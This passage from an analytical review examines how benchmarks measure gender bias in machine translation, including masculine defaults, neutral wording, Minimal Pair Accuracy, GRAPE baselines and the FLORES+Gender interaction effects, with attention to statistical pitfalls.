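Rescigno and colleagues take the opposite approach in their ConGA guidelines. They explicitly reject the masculine as a neutral default and tag every such form in the Italian as masculine. In one English sentence, "they" promised a suspect called Brendan that honesty would set him free, although they were "completely convinced" of his guilt. The English "they" is tagged A2. Both systems in the study translated "convinced" as *convinti*, a masculine plural, which is tagged M2. The change from A to M counts as bias, even though a translator following the traditional rule would also write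 *convinti*.

The outputs that the guidelines call errors are harder to defend as a convention. In a sentence about women who had to leave their jobs when they got married, both systems first used the feminine *sposate* ("married") and then the masculine pronoun *li* for the same women. No convention justifies *li*, because the group contains no men. An Italian word with one form for both genders, such as *sensibili* ("sensitive"), gets no tag.

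The study compared TowerLLM, a 7-billion-parameter language model specialised for translation, with mBART, an older multilingual model. The counts below cover the referents that the researchers could match between the English and the Italian.

| Gender in the English | TowerLLM | mBART |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 173 correct, 0 made feminine | 165 correct, 2 made feminine |
| Feminine | 104 correct, 8 made masculine | 88 correct, 25 made masculine |
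| Ambiguous | 215 made masculine, 35 made feminine | 221 made masculine, 29 made feminine |

If every masculine for an ambiguous referent counts as bias, TowerLLM and mBART are almost equally biased, because TowerLLM chose the masculine in 86% of these cases and mBART in 88%. If the unmarked masculine is accepted as a convention, only errors count, and TowerLLM is a large improvement on mBART. TowerLLM got the gender right for all of the men and 93% of the women, a gap of 7 points, while mBART got it right for 99% of the men and 78% of the women, a gap of 21 points.

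The study's summary scores combine the two questions. Precision for the masculine is the share of masculine tags in the Italian that match a masculine tag in the English. TowerLLM's was only 32%, even though it turned just eight women into men. The low figure is largely due to the 215 ambiguous referents, and excluding them would raise precision to about 53%.

Recall for the feminine is similarly misleading, because a correct translation lowers it if the woman's gender doesn't show. Italian often drops the pronoun or uses a word like *sensibili*, which has the same form for men and women. TowerLLM's recall of 35% therefore doesn't mean that it translated two-thirds of the women as men.

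The tags also don't distinguish between groups, people in general and individuals, so nobody can tell how many of the 215 masculines are like *convinti*, which traditional grammar requires for a mixed group, and how many refer to one person.

Labelling each ambiguous referent as a group, people in general or an individual would solve that problem, though not the reliance on a single annotator. Users could then apply either view of the masculine to the same translations and see how much the result changes.

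### Tests that look for neutral wording

Neutral wording can avoid the dispute because it neither excludes women nor relies on readers to include them. *Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) tested how often systems use neutral wording in German, and compiled a dictionary of 115 nouns, each in four versions. For "counsellor", these are the masculine *Berater*, the feminine *Beraterin*, the neutral plural *Beratende* and the inclusive *Berater\*in*.

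They then searched Wikipedia and European Parliament debates for the English plurals of these nouns. They kept passages in which the group was mixed or its gender was unclear, such as one about "bloggers" who reviewed a computer operating system. The convention calls for the masculine in these cases. When GPT-3.5 and DeepL translated 433 passages, about 85% of the nouns were masculine, about 15% were neutral, and roughly 1% were feminine or inclusive.

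The share of neutral translations reflects German vocabulary more than the systems' attention to gender. Most neutral translations were of words with a common neutral plural in German, such as *Reisende* for "travellers" and *Angehörige* for "relatives". The same systems would look more inclusive on a test set with more words like "travellers" and fewer like "bloggers". Lardelli and colleagues also point out that they didn't control for other people in the passages, whose gender could have influenced the translations.

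They had to classify the forms by hand. When they asked GPT-4 to classify 215 translations, it recognised only three of the 26 neutral forms. A benchmark that relied on such a program would miss most of the neutral forms it was supposed to reward.

A better test is whether a system's translations become more neutral when the source doesn't specify gender. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, ran this test on 21 systems' translations of dialogues the researchers had written for WMT24. They compared sentences that reveal the gender of the person an adjective describes with nearly identical ones that don't. Neutral translations didn't require new spellings. In Spanish, for example, "fit" can be translated as *fuerte*, which is the same for women and men, or as *en forma*.

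Even when the English stated the gender, 39% of the Spanish adjectives were neutral on average, compared with 19% in Czech and Icelandic. A simple count of neutral forms would therefore reward systems for words they would have used anyway. When the adjective described "I" or "you", which left the gender open, the share of neutral translations changed by at most 3 percentage points for any system in any of the three languages.

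The singular "they" had more effect, but only on five systems, two in Icelandic and three in Czech. The largest change was in Claude 3.5's Icelandic translations, where the neutral share rose from 22% to 40%. This was mainly because the model wrote two endings at once, as in *huglítil(l)* ("cautious"), which still covers only the feminine and masculine forms. In Spanish, "they" had no effect on any system. These adjectives all describe individuals, so the systems might behave differently with a group such as "the researchers".

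The mGeNTE benchmark counts only neutral wording as correct when the English leaves gender open. Under that rule, *los investigadores* is wrong, even though Spanish grammar allows the masculine for a group whose gender is unspecified. The rule tests whether a system can follow a policy of neutral language, but a low score doesn't show that the system makes mistakes in ordinary Spanish.

Newer work applies the same standard to the programs that score translations. *FairQE* (2026) tests several programs that estimate quality without a reference translation, including COMETKiwi and MetricX. One test set uses gender-ambiguous sentences to check whether the programs score neutral wording higher than an unnecessary masculine or feminine. Another reuses the contextual sentences from MT-GenEval but removes the preceding text that gave the person's gender, so either gender is now correct. If a program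 scores the masculine higher than neutral wording in such cases, a translation system that switches to neutral wording will lose points.

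## Telling a masculine default apart from use of the evidence

A convention can justify a masculine form for someone of unknown gender, but not for a woman referred to as "she" in the sentence. For a man, the masculine is correct whether the system used the pronoun or defaulted to the masculine, so correct translations of men provide very little evidence that it used the pronoun.

Suppose a test has 100 sentences about men and 100 about women, identical except for the pronoun that gives the person's gender. A system that uses the pronoun in 80% of sentences and writes the masculine in the rest gets the gender right in 80 of the sentences about men because of the pronoun and in the other 20 by default, so it scores 100% for men. A system that always writes the masculine gets the same score for men. The third system in the table uses the pronoun in 60% of sentences and otherwise picks a gender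 at random.

| System | Men right | Women right | Gender gap | Sum of the two accuracies minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 |
| Uses the pronoun 80% of the time, otherwise masculine | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 80 |
| Uses the pronoun 60% of the time, otherwise random | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 60 |

A system that never uses the pronoun can therefore score perfectly for men, while one that does use it can score lower. The gender gap is also an unreliable measure of pronoun use, since the system with no gap uses the pronoun less than the one with a gap of 20 points. The last column shows how often each system uses the pronoun. If a system ignores the pronoun, any gender it picks is right for one version of the sentence and wrong for the other, so its two accuracies add up to about 100%.

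*Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2024) compares two English–German models on MT-GenEval sentences in which only the preceding text gives the person's gender. One model translated each sentence alone, and the other also received preceding text. The paper measures how often each model assigned a higher probability to the correct translation than to the same translation with the wrong gender. The model without context did so for 92% of men and 16% of women, and the model with context did so for 91% and 47%. The scores for men were nearly the same, even though only the second model had the evidence.

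In a Basque–Spanish test on parliamentary text, adding context with no information about gender left total accuracy at 50%, but accuracy rose from 90% to 98% for men and fell from 10% to 2% for women. With context from TED talks instead, accuracy was 88% for men and 12% for women. Gete and Etchegoyhen suggest that parliamentary context strengthens the masculine default because parliamentary text strongly favours masculine forms.

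### Minimal Pair Accuracy

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a score that a masculine default cannot raise. They took pairs of WinoMT sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA) is the share of pairs in which the Italian translation has the feminine (*la bibliotecaria*) for "she" and the masculine (*il bibliotecario*) for "he". MT-GenEval also requires both translations in a pair to be right, but it accepts translations that show no gender.

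The table gives results for three open translation models from that study and three language models that Manna and colleagues tested in 2026. All six translated from English into Italian. The last column shows Prior Bias, a separate measure that the later study introduced.

| Model | Men right | Women right | MPA | Masculine share without a gender cue (Prior Bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | – |
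| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Llama2 scores eight points higher than TowerInstruct on men, but its MPA is barely a third as high. Judging the models only by their translations of references to men would therefore favor Llama2, even though it adapts to the pronoun less often.

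A system that picked a gender at random for every sentence would score about 25% on MPA. Three of the six models score below that because they rarely change the noun's gender, not because they are worse than chance at understanding pronouns.

A score above 25% could come from random variation, but the published accuracies make this unlikely for mBART. It was right on 76.6% of the versions that fit the stereotype for the job and 54.0% of those that don't. With an MPA of 38.5%, this means it got both versions wrong in only about 8% of pairs, even when translations where the software found no gender are counted as wrong. Random choice would get both wrong as often as both right.

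Most of the successes are in jobs associated with women. If half the pairs involve such jobs, as the published accuracies imply, OPUS-MT got both versions right in about 10% of those pairs and in 2% of the pairs with jobs associated with men. For mBART, the figures are about 48% and 29%. All three older models could switch between a male and a female librarian, but none produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. A system can start from the feminine for a job associated with women and then needs only to respond to "he", whereas for a job associated with men it has to respond to "she" and overcome both the stereotype and the masculine default.

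Even a correct feminine form doesn't prove that the system used the pronoun. OPUS-MT was right for 9.2% of women in stereotypically male jobs, but it got both sentences right in only about 2% of the "he"/"she" pairs with those jobs. In the other 7%, it translated "she" correctly but failed to produce a recognisable masculine form when the sentence had "he". One possible reason is that some nouns, such as *guardia* ("guard"), are grammatically feminine even when they refer to a man.

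### Prior Bias and the effect of instruction tuning

MPA measures how often a model adapts to the pronoun, but not which gender it uses when the pronoun doesn't indicate one. To measure that, Manna and colleagues made a neutral version of WinoMT with "they" in place of "he" or "she", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Prior Bias is the split between masculine and feminine forms in the translations of these sentences, excluding translations in which the software can't detect a gender.

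The three language models are successive stages in training the same model, so comparing them shows what each stage changed. Llama2 is a general model with 7 billion parameters. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of translation instructions and good responses.

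The additional text made little difference. Instruction tuning tripled MPA and reduced the share of masculine translations when there was no cue from 85.6% to 75.2%. The model therefore adapted to the pronoun more often, but it also wrote the feminine more often when there was no pronoun to justify it. Measuring only the accuracy for women couldn't have separated these two changes, because either one would raise it.

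Using both measures also makes the drop in accuracy for men easier to understand. TowerBase got many men right only because it made nearly everyone masculine, so weakening that default makes some of those translations wrong. Part of the drop may instead come from translations with no detectable gender, which count as errors and whose share rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

The researchers also looked for the change inside the models by measuring attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on one word while producing another. In one part of the network, the weight on a feminine pronoun as the model wrote the occupation was 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before instruction tuning, although the translations improved only afterwards. Manna and colleagues suggest that TowerBase had already learned to pick up the pronoun and that instruction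 tuning made the information affect the output. That is plausible, but attention weights show only a correlation, and these come only from pairs that the models translated correctly.

Prior Bias can miss stereotyping. A model that made every mechanic masculine and every nurse feminine would look balanced, with a masculine share of 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. The overall share also doesn't distinguish bias from the convention of using the masculine for people of unknown gender. In some sentences, "they" could also be plural and refer to both people, which might itself encourage a masculine translation.

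### Comparing the probabilities

A finished translation shows only the most probable gender. A model that gives the masculine a probability of 51% will typically write it as consistently as one that gives it 99%. Measures based on probabilities can distinguish these models.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) sets two conditions for an unbiased model. The model should prefer a translation with the correct gender when the source gives the person's gender, and it should be more uncertain when the source doesn't. A strong masculine default violates the second condition, because the model remains confident of the masculine when it has no evidence for it.

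To measure uncertainty, they randomly sample 128 translations of each sentence from the model and calculate a form of entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is. For each translation, a program scores how similar the translation is in meaning to each of the others, from 0 to 1, and takes the negative logarithm of the average score. The entropy is the average of these logarithmic values, and it is zero if all 128 translations are identical.

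The next table shows the results from the 2025 version of the work, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, for two open translation models. An unbiased model should have a higher value in the ambiguous column.

| Target language | OPUS-MT, gender given | OPUS-MT, ambiguous | M2M100, gender given | M2M100, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
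| French | 1.79 | 1.43 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.83 | 2.29 |

In Spanish and French, both models were less uncertain when the gender was ambiguous than when it was given, though they should have been more uncertain. Yet when the gender was given, they were most accurate in these two languages, at 62% to 71%, compared with 45% to 49% in Ukrainian and Russian. The 2026 version added Italian, German and Greek and a newer language model, Tower+, and again found that accurate models were not necessarily more uncertain when the gender was ambiguous.

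In one example, a mechanic called to say that "he", "she" or "they" had completed the repair. With "she", 43 of OPUS-MT's 128 Spanish translations used the feminine for the mechanic, so the pronoun had some effect, although the masculine was still more likely. With "they", every translation in all four languages used the masculine.

The team also tested a version of OPUS-MT debiased by removing gender associations from its internal representations of occupations. In Ukrainian, feminine translations for "she" rose from 72 of 128 to all 128, but the model also translated "mechanic" as feminine every time for "they". An accuracy score would reflect only the improvement, while the entropy measure penalises the new feminine default as it would a masculine one.

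A drawback of entropy is that it also measures variation unrelated to gender. OPUS-MT's Spanish translations of the mechanic sentence had an entropy of 0.75 with "he" and 0.74 with "they", although the mechanic was masculine in every translation, so all of that variation must come from other differences in wording. Comparing ambiguous and unambiguous sentences removes some of this noise, but replacing "he" with "they" may also change how much the rest of the sentence varies. A stricter version of the measure that counts only the noun's gender would avoid this problem, but it would miss Russian sentences in which the noun is masculine and the verb feminine.

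### What a default does to reference-based scores

A masculine default also affects tests that score the whole translation against a reference. It can explain why translations from English in Multilingual HolisticBias scored more than 8 spBLEU points higher against masculine references than against feminine ones.

NLLB-200 translated "I'm an alcoholic" as *Yo soy un alcohólico*, which matches the masculine reference exactly. The feminine reference, *Yo soy una alcohólica*, differs in two of five words, counting the full stop as a word. The same correct translation therefore has a TER of 0% against the masculine reference and 40% against the feminine one.

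The size of such a gap depends on grammar as well as on the strength of the default. In "I have friends who are homemakers", the two Spanish references differ in two of eight words, so a system that always writes the masculine would have a TER gap of 25 points. The same system would have a gap of 40 points on the sentence about the alcoholic. Costa-jussà and colleagues found their largest gaps in Arabic (26.4 spBLEU points), Spanish (22.6) and Slovak (17.6). The default isn't necessarily stronger in Arabic than in Slovak, because the Arabic references may differ in more words. Where a sentence had no masculine or feminine reference, the team substituted a neutral or generic one, which can also reduce the gap.

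Another result is better evidence that the system's outputs are mostly masculine. When Costa-jussà and colleagues scored each output against the masculine and feminine references together, the average was only 0.7 points higher than with the masculine reference alone. If many outputs had been feminine, adding the feminine reference should have raised the score more. One of the few feminine outputs was *Yo soy una ama de casa* for "I'm a homemaker", which fits a stereotype.

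These scores show a preference for masculine forms, but they can't show that the system ignored evidence of gender, because the English contained none. They also don't show that the masculine translations were wrong. Costa-jussà and colleagues note that "friends", which appears in one of their three sentence patterns, could refer to a mixed group, for which Spanish traditionally uses the masculine.

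A masculine default for Spanish or Arabic word forms can't explain the 3.8-point gap for translation into English. NLLB-200 correctly translated *Tengo amigos huérfanos* as "I have friends who are orphans", but mistranslated *Tengo amigas huérfanas* as "I have friends who are widows". Errors like this contributed to the gap.

### Half and half, or the real workforce

When the source text doesn't indicate a person's gender, bias is visible only in the total numbers of masculine and feminine translations, and judging those totals requires a baseline. ConGA uses plain counts, which implicitly makes an even split the neutral baseline.

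In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Farkas and Németh (2020) argue for measuring bias against the real workforce. They say that a departure from 50:50 may only reflect that most occupations are not evenly divided, and they define bias as an exaggeration of existing differences. They also recognise that a system that always gives the same translation can't reproduce a proportion. If 60% of the people in a job are women, the best it can do is write "she" every time, which misrepresents the 40% who are men. Writing "he" every time would misrepresent the 60% who are women. Their score is the excess error divided by the unavoidable error, so "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5 and "she" scores zero.

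They used this method in April 2020 to test Google Translate on 742 occupations, in Hungarian sentences with the gender-neutral pronoun *ő*. Judged against the Hungarian census, 35% of the English pronouns were wrong. The system wrote "he" for 67% of the jobs held mostly by women, and "she" for 14% of those held mostly by men. Judged against US statistics, which cover fewer occupations, 44% of the pronouns were wrong. The translations matched a survey of which jobs Hungarians consider masculine or feminine better than they matched either set of employment figures.

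Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, developed a measure that works with either baseline. GRAPE, short for Gender RAtio ProbabilitiEs, compares the share of one gender in the translations with its share in the baseline:

GRAPE-M = (masculine share in the translations − masculine share in the baseline) / masculine share in the baseline

GRAPE-F is the same calculation for feminine forms. A value of 0 means the shares match, 1 means the form is twice as common as in the baseline, and −1 means it never occurs. Neutral translations don't count.

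Murillo and colleagues applied GRAPE to WinoMTeus, their Basque version of WinoMT. GPT-4o translated the English sentences, and the team corrected the translations and adapted them to Basque life, for example by changing currencies and emergency numbers. English sentences that differed only in "he" and "she" became identical in Basque, and removing the duplicates left 1,827 sentences. Fourteen systems translated these into both Spanish and French, and a fifteenth into Spanish only. Claude Sonnet 4 extracted the occupations, with 95.5% accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences. The team then compared each occupation's gender with July 2025 figures from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service.

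The correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of feminine translations was highest for GPT-5 in Spanish, at 0.487, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between jobs. The lowest in Spanish was 0.066, for Llama 3.1 8B. In French, the highest was 0.430, for NLLB-200.

A correlation shows whether a system uses feminine forms more often for jobs with a higher share of women, but not whether it uses them often enough to match that share. Suppose a system used the feminine for 9% of people in a job that is 90% female, 3% in a job that is 30% female, and so on in the same proportion. Its correlation with the workforce would be 1, but it would use the masculine for nearly everyone. A moderate correlation is therefore compatible with the other main finding, that all the systems overused the masculine, even for jobs held mostly by women.

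Housekeepers are the most extreme case. Women make up 96.5% of them in the Basque statistics, but the GRAPE-M score was 23.4 in Spanish and 24.6 in French. The Spanish score corresponds to a masculine form in about 85% of translations. The table compares this result with three hypothetical systems under both baselines.

| Translations of "housekeeper" | GRAPE-M, half-and-half baseline | GRAPE-M, workforce baseline |
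|---|---|---|
| 3.5% masculine, as in the workforce | −0.93 | 0 |
| 50% masculine | 0 | 13.3 |
| About 85% masculine, as measured in Spanish | 0.7 | 23.4 |
| Always masculine | 1 | 27.6 |

A system that is perfect by one baseline is strongly biased by the other. The workforce scores are so high because the formula divides by the small share of men, which also makes it hard to compare occupations. Receptionists, 89.3% of whom are women, had a GRAPE-M of only 7.7 in Spanish. Yet that corresponds to about 93% masculine translations, more than for housekeepers. (For cashiers, the published Spanish score of 6.9 is slightly above the maximum of 6.6 that the formula allows, so at least one of the figures must be a little off.)

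The same division makes a feminine excess look small in jobs that are mostly female. In a job that is 85% female, a system that translated every person as feminine would have a GRAPE-F of no more than 0.18. Murillo and colleagues report a value of 0.18 for nurses in Spanish and describe the excess as very weak.

The main objection to the workforce baseline is that it rewards a system for reproducing inequality. According to Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, translations that match occupations to the expected gender can reinforce segregation by shaping ideas about who does which job. The formula can also understate the disappearance of a minority. Women are 3.2% of mechanics in the US figures that Manna and colleagues cite, so a system that never wrote a female mechanic would have a GRAPE-M of only 0.03, although its GRAPE-F would be −1, the lowest possible value.

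It is also unclear which workforce's statistics to use. A Basque sentence translated for readers in Paris could be about a housekeeper in Bilbao, in Paris or in a nineteenth-century novel. Even accurate statistics describe a group, so they can make one gender more likely for the person in the sentence without making the other translation wrong.

For housekeepers, the choice of baseline changes only the size of the bias, because 85% masculine is too high by either baseline. For mechanics, a system that always writes the masculine is almost perfect by one baseline and as biased as it can be by the other. The unmarked masculine could explain both results, and Murillo and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to that convention. But the convention would make nurses masculine too, and several of the systems made them mostly feminine.

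## FLORES+Gender: what happens when all three features are labelled

Murillo and colleagues built FLORES+Gender to test translation into Basque, whereas WinoMTeus tests translation out of it. FLORES+Gender measures the quality gap, and its labels for names, several people in one sentence, and unmarked masculines let researchers compare the gap with and without each feature. The differences were small and mostly hard to distinguish from chance, except possibly for the unmarked masculine.

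### How the team made the sentence pairs

Murillo and colleagues took the sentences from FLORES+, a set of 1,012 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage with translations into about 200 languages. They found gendered references to people in 363 of the Spanish sentences and 155 of the English ones. Spanish has more because it marks gender on more kinds of words. For each sentence, they prepared a masculine and a feminine version by hand, along with matching Basque reference translations. They published the benchmark in the proceedings of LREC, a language resources conference held in May 2026.

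The method follows Costa-jussà and colleagues, but their masculine and feminine versions shared one English reference. In FLORES+Gender each version has its own Basque reference, so a difference in score can also come from the wording of the references.

The table gives the share of sentences with each label, and the number of sentences in brackets.

| Label | Spanish (363 sentences) | English (155 sentences) |
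|---|---|---|
| Several people with a stated gender | 24.52% (89) | 29.03% (45) |
| Proper names | 19.65% (about 71) | 49.68% (77) |
| Unmarked masculine | 60.01% (about 218) | Not applicable |

Two of the counts are approximate because no whole number of sentences out of 363 gives 19.65% or 60.01%. The closest are 71 (19.56%) and 218 (60.06%), so the published percentages probably contain small errors.

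When a sentence contained a name, the team replaced it with one of the other gender, preferring names with a similar spelling and cultural origin, such as Cristina and Cristian. For very famous people, such as Fernando Alonso, they used a plausible alternative where the context allowed. This is more careful than picking names at random, though even similar names can differ in how common they are and how well a system handles them.

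When a sentence mentioned several people, they changed the gender of only the main subject or the most relevant person. So the feminine version of the sentence about the driver who hit a photographer would presumably have *la conductora* but keep the masculine *el fotógrafo*.

The team also corrected typos, missing words and agreement errors that they found in the original sentences.

### The overall gaps

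Fifteen systems translated from each source language. Seven are general-purpose language models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Latxa, which is Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. Four are translation models, including NLLB-200 and two from HiTZ, the authors' research centre, one for each source language. The other four are online services: Google Translate, Elia, Batua and the Basque Government's Itzuli.

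The team scored the translations with chrF++ and TER. Because a lower TER is better, they reversed the sign of the TER differences, so a positive number always means the masculine versions did better. They describe a value of +1.59 for Itzuli as a lower TER on masculine sentences, which confirms this reading.

A gap of half a point could easily be luck, so the team tested it with paired approximate randomization. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program goes through the sentence pairs, swaps the masculine and feminine results of each pair with even odds, and then recalculates the gap. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) recommends this test over the common alternative, bootstrap resampling, because it is less prone to finding differences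 between equally good systems.

From Spanish, the chrF++ gaps range from 0.49 points in favour of the feminine versions (NLLB-200) to 0.43 points in favour of the masculine ones (Batua). Eleven of the 15 systems score higher on the masculine versions, but the average gap is only 0.08 points.

When translating from English, 13 of the 15 systems lean feminine on chrF++, by 0.40 points on average and by 1.50 for NLLB-200. Murillo and colleagues see no consistent direction in the English results. That fits TER better than chrF++, because on TER seven systems lean masculine and eight feminine.

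Five of these 60 gaps reach p < 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. Three of the five favour the masculine, all in translation from Spanish (Batua on chrF++ and TER, Google Translate on TER). The other two favour the feminine, both in translation from English (Claude Sonnet 4 and NLLB-200 on chrF++).

Llama 3.1 8B has strange TER gaps of 21 points from Spanish and 61 points from English, both in favour of the feminine versions, but its chrF++ gaps are 0.22 points and zero. Murillo and colleagues don't explain these values, but a likely cause is that the model sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times. Every extra word raises TER, which has no upper limit. If the English set's references have 20 words on average, they contain about 3,100 words in total, and one masculine output with 1,900 extra words could produce the 61-point gap. The same output would lower chrF++ much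 less, since chrF++ can't fall below zero.

The randomization test handles such cases well. If a single output causes the whole gap, swapping it reverses the gap's direction but not its size, so nearly every shuffled gap is as large as the real one and the p-value is close to 1. Neither of Llama's very large gaps is significant.

### Comparing the gap with and without a feature

Comparing raw scores for sentences with and without a label would reveal little, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Jourdan and colleagues found average BLEU scores on FairTranslate of 49.2 for long sentences that stated gender, 40.5 for other sentences that stated it and 37.7 for ambiguous ones. They attributed the differences to BLEU rather than to the translation systems, and COMET, a neural scorer, gave the ambiguous sentences higher scores.

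Murillo and colleagues therefore compare gender gaps. The interaction effect is the gap in sentences with a feature minus the gap in sentences without it. If a group of sentences is harder to translate overall, both the masculine and the feminine scores fall, and the gap can stay the same.

The next table shows the calculation for two invented systems, with scores in chrF++.

| System | Sentences | Masculine versions | Feminine versions | Gap |
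|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | With an unmarked masculine | 52.0 | 50.5 | 1.5 |
| A | Without | 49.0 | 48.5 | 0.5 |
| B | With an unmarked masculine | 52.0 | 51.8 | 0.2 |
| B | Without | 49.0 | 49.8 | −0.8 |

The interaction effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 for system A and 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0 for system B. But system A does better on the masculine versions in both groups of sentences, while system B does almost equally well on both versions of sentences with an unmarked masculine and better on the feminine versions of the rest. A positive interaction effect therefore doesn't mean that a system translates the masculine versions of the labelled sentences better.

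### Results by feature

The benchmark yields 150 interaction effects, from 15 systems, two scores and five combinations of source language and feature. The table lists the 17 effects with a p-value below 0.1. Positive numbers favour the masculine.

| Feature and source | p < 0.05 | p between 0.05 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Several people, Spanish | HiTZ: chrF++ 0.84 | Itzuli: TER 1.59 |
| Several people, English | HiTZ: chrF++ 2.27, TER 4.53 | Llama 3.1 70B: chrF++ 1.57 |
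| Names, Spanish | Elia: TER −2.43 | Elia: chrF++ −1.00; NLLB-200: chrF++ −1.44 |
| Names, English | DeepSeek: TER 4.23 | Latxa 70B: chrF++ 1.87; Batua: TER 3.30; Itzuli: TER 2.38 |
| Unmarked masculine, Spanish | NLLB-200: chrF++ 1.88, TER 2.05; Elia: chrF++ 1.19, TER 1.89; Itzuli: chrF++ 1.05 | None |

The published tables are easy to misread because they use stars differently. One star means p < 0.05 in the table of overall gaps but p < 0.1 in the table of interaction effects, where two stars mean p < 0.05. The text calls results at both levels "significant".

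Murillo and colleagues report that, of the three features, the unmarked masculine had the most consistent effect. They write that NLLB-200, Itzuli and Elia did better on sentences with an unmarked masculine than on their feminine counterparts.

We can estimate how much better from the published numbers if we assume that the overall gap is roughly the average of the gaps in the two groups, weighted by the number of sentences. On that assumption, NLLB-200's chrF++ gap was about 0.3 points in favour of the masculine in sentences with the feature and 1.6 points in favour of the feminine in sentences without it. NLLB-200, which has the largest effect, therefore resembles the invented system B. For Itzuli and Elia, the estimates are about 0.6 points in favour of the masculine with the feature and 0.4 to 0.5 points in favour of the feminine without it.

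Batua doesn't fit the pattern. In translation from Spanish, it has the clearest overall advantage for the masculine, yet its chrF++ interaction effect for the unmarked masculine is −0.41, so the advantage must come mainly from other sentences.

In translations from Spanish, Elia and NLLB-200 did relatively better on the feminine versions of sentences that contained a name, such as that of the singer Kavita Paudwal. In translations from English, DeepSeek, Latxa 70B, Batua and Itzuli did relatively better on the masculine versions of such sentences. Only the TER results for Elia and DeepSeek are statistically significant (p < 0.05).

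The opposite directions are puzzling, because both sets come from the same 1,012 sentences and probably share many of the names. A difference in the sentences without names may explain this. In Spanish, most of them have an unmarked masculine, and if that feature favours the masculine, sentences with names will seem to favour the feminine by comparison.

A rough calculation shows how large this could be. If seven of the 71 Spanish sentences with names (10%) also had an unmarked masculine, the other 211 unmarked masculines would be among the 292 sentences without names (72%). Multiplying this difference of 62 percentage points by NLLB-200's effect of 1.88 for the unmarked masculine gives about 1.2, which would be most of its apparent effect of 1.44 for names. For Elia, the same difference would account for about three-quarters of the chrF++ effect and half of the TER effect.

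**Several people.** HiTZ's models did relatively better on masculine versions in both directions. The two models are separate, so this is somewhat less likely to be due to chance, but they come from the same group and the Basque references have a common origin.

This result is weak evidence about gender interference, because it reflects overall translation quality. The rewriting rule also makes the cause of the difference hard to identify. For example, if only Liggins's gender changes in the English sentence "Liggins followed in his father's footsteps and entered a career in medicine," the feminine version has "her father's footsteps". The masculine version has two men and the feminine version has a woman and a man, so a system that is worse at sentences with mixed genders would appear to be worse at sentences about women.

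Adding "his mother's footsteps" and "her mother's footsteps" would separate the two explanations. If the system has trouble with women, "her mother's" should be the hardest of the four. If it has trouble with mixed genders, "her father's" and "his mother's" should be harder than the other two.

### How many of the effects could be chance

Ten of the 150 interaction effects reach p < 0.05. About 7.5 would do so by chance if gender and the three features had no effect. Seventeen reach p < 0.1, where chance would produce 15.

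The results are not spread evenly across the features, however, as the next table shows. It also gives the average chrF++ effect and the number of systems on each side, including those without significant results. Each row covers 30 tests, of which about 1.5 would be significant by chance.

| Feature and source | Average chrF++ effect | Systems leaning masculine | Systems leaning feminine | Tests with p < 0.05 |
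|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several people, Spanish | 0.15 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Names, Spanish | −0.35 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Unmarked masculine, Spanish | 0.45 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Several people, English | 1.07 | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Names, English | 0.33 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Half of the ten significant results concern the unmarked masculine. The other four rows have five significant results in 120 tests at p < 0.05, slightly fewer than the six expected by chance. At p < 0.1 they have 12, as expected by chance. The results for names and for several people in one sentence are therefore about what we would expect if neither affected individual systems.

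For the unmarked masculine, five or more significant results in 30 independent tests would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. This figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a reader would have noticed an excess in any of the five rows, and the probability that at least one row has five or more by chance is about 8%.

The tests are also not independent. ChrF++ and TER score the same translations, so a system that does well on one tends to do well on the other, and NLLB-200 and Elia account for four of the five results. All the systems translate the same sentences and are scored against the same references, so a few oddly worded feminine versions could lower the scores of many systems at once. This makes the 15 systems much weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments.

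Murillo and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it to 0.00033 here, or to 0.0017 if only the 30 tests on the unmarked masculine are counted. No interaction effect is marked as reaching p < 0.01, the strictest level they list, so apparently none would survive either correction.

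The unmarked masculine may still have an effect. It is the best candidate for a follow-up because 12 of the 15 systems differ in the same direction and there is a plausible mechanism. A new set of Spanish sentences, with the unmarked masculine as the only planned comparison, would test this much better than further analysis of these 363.

### Small groups

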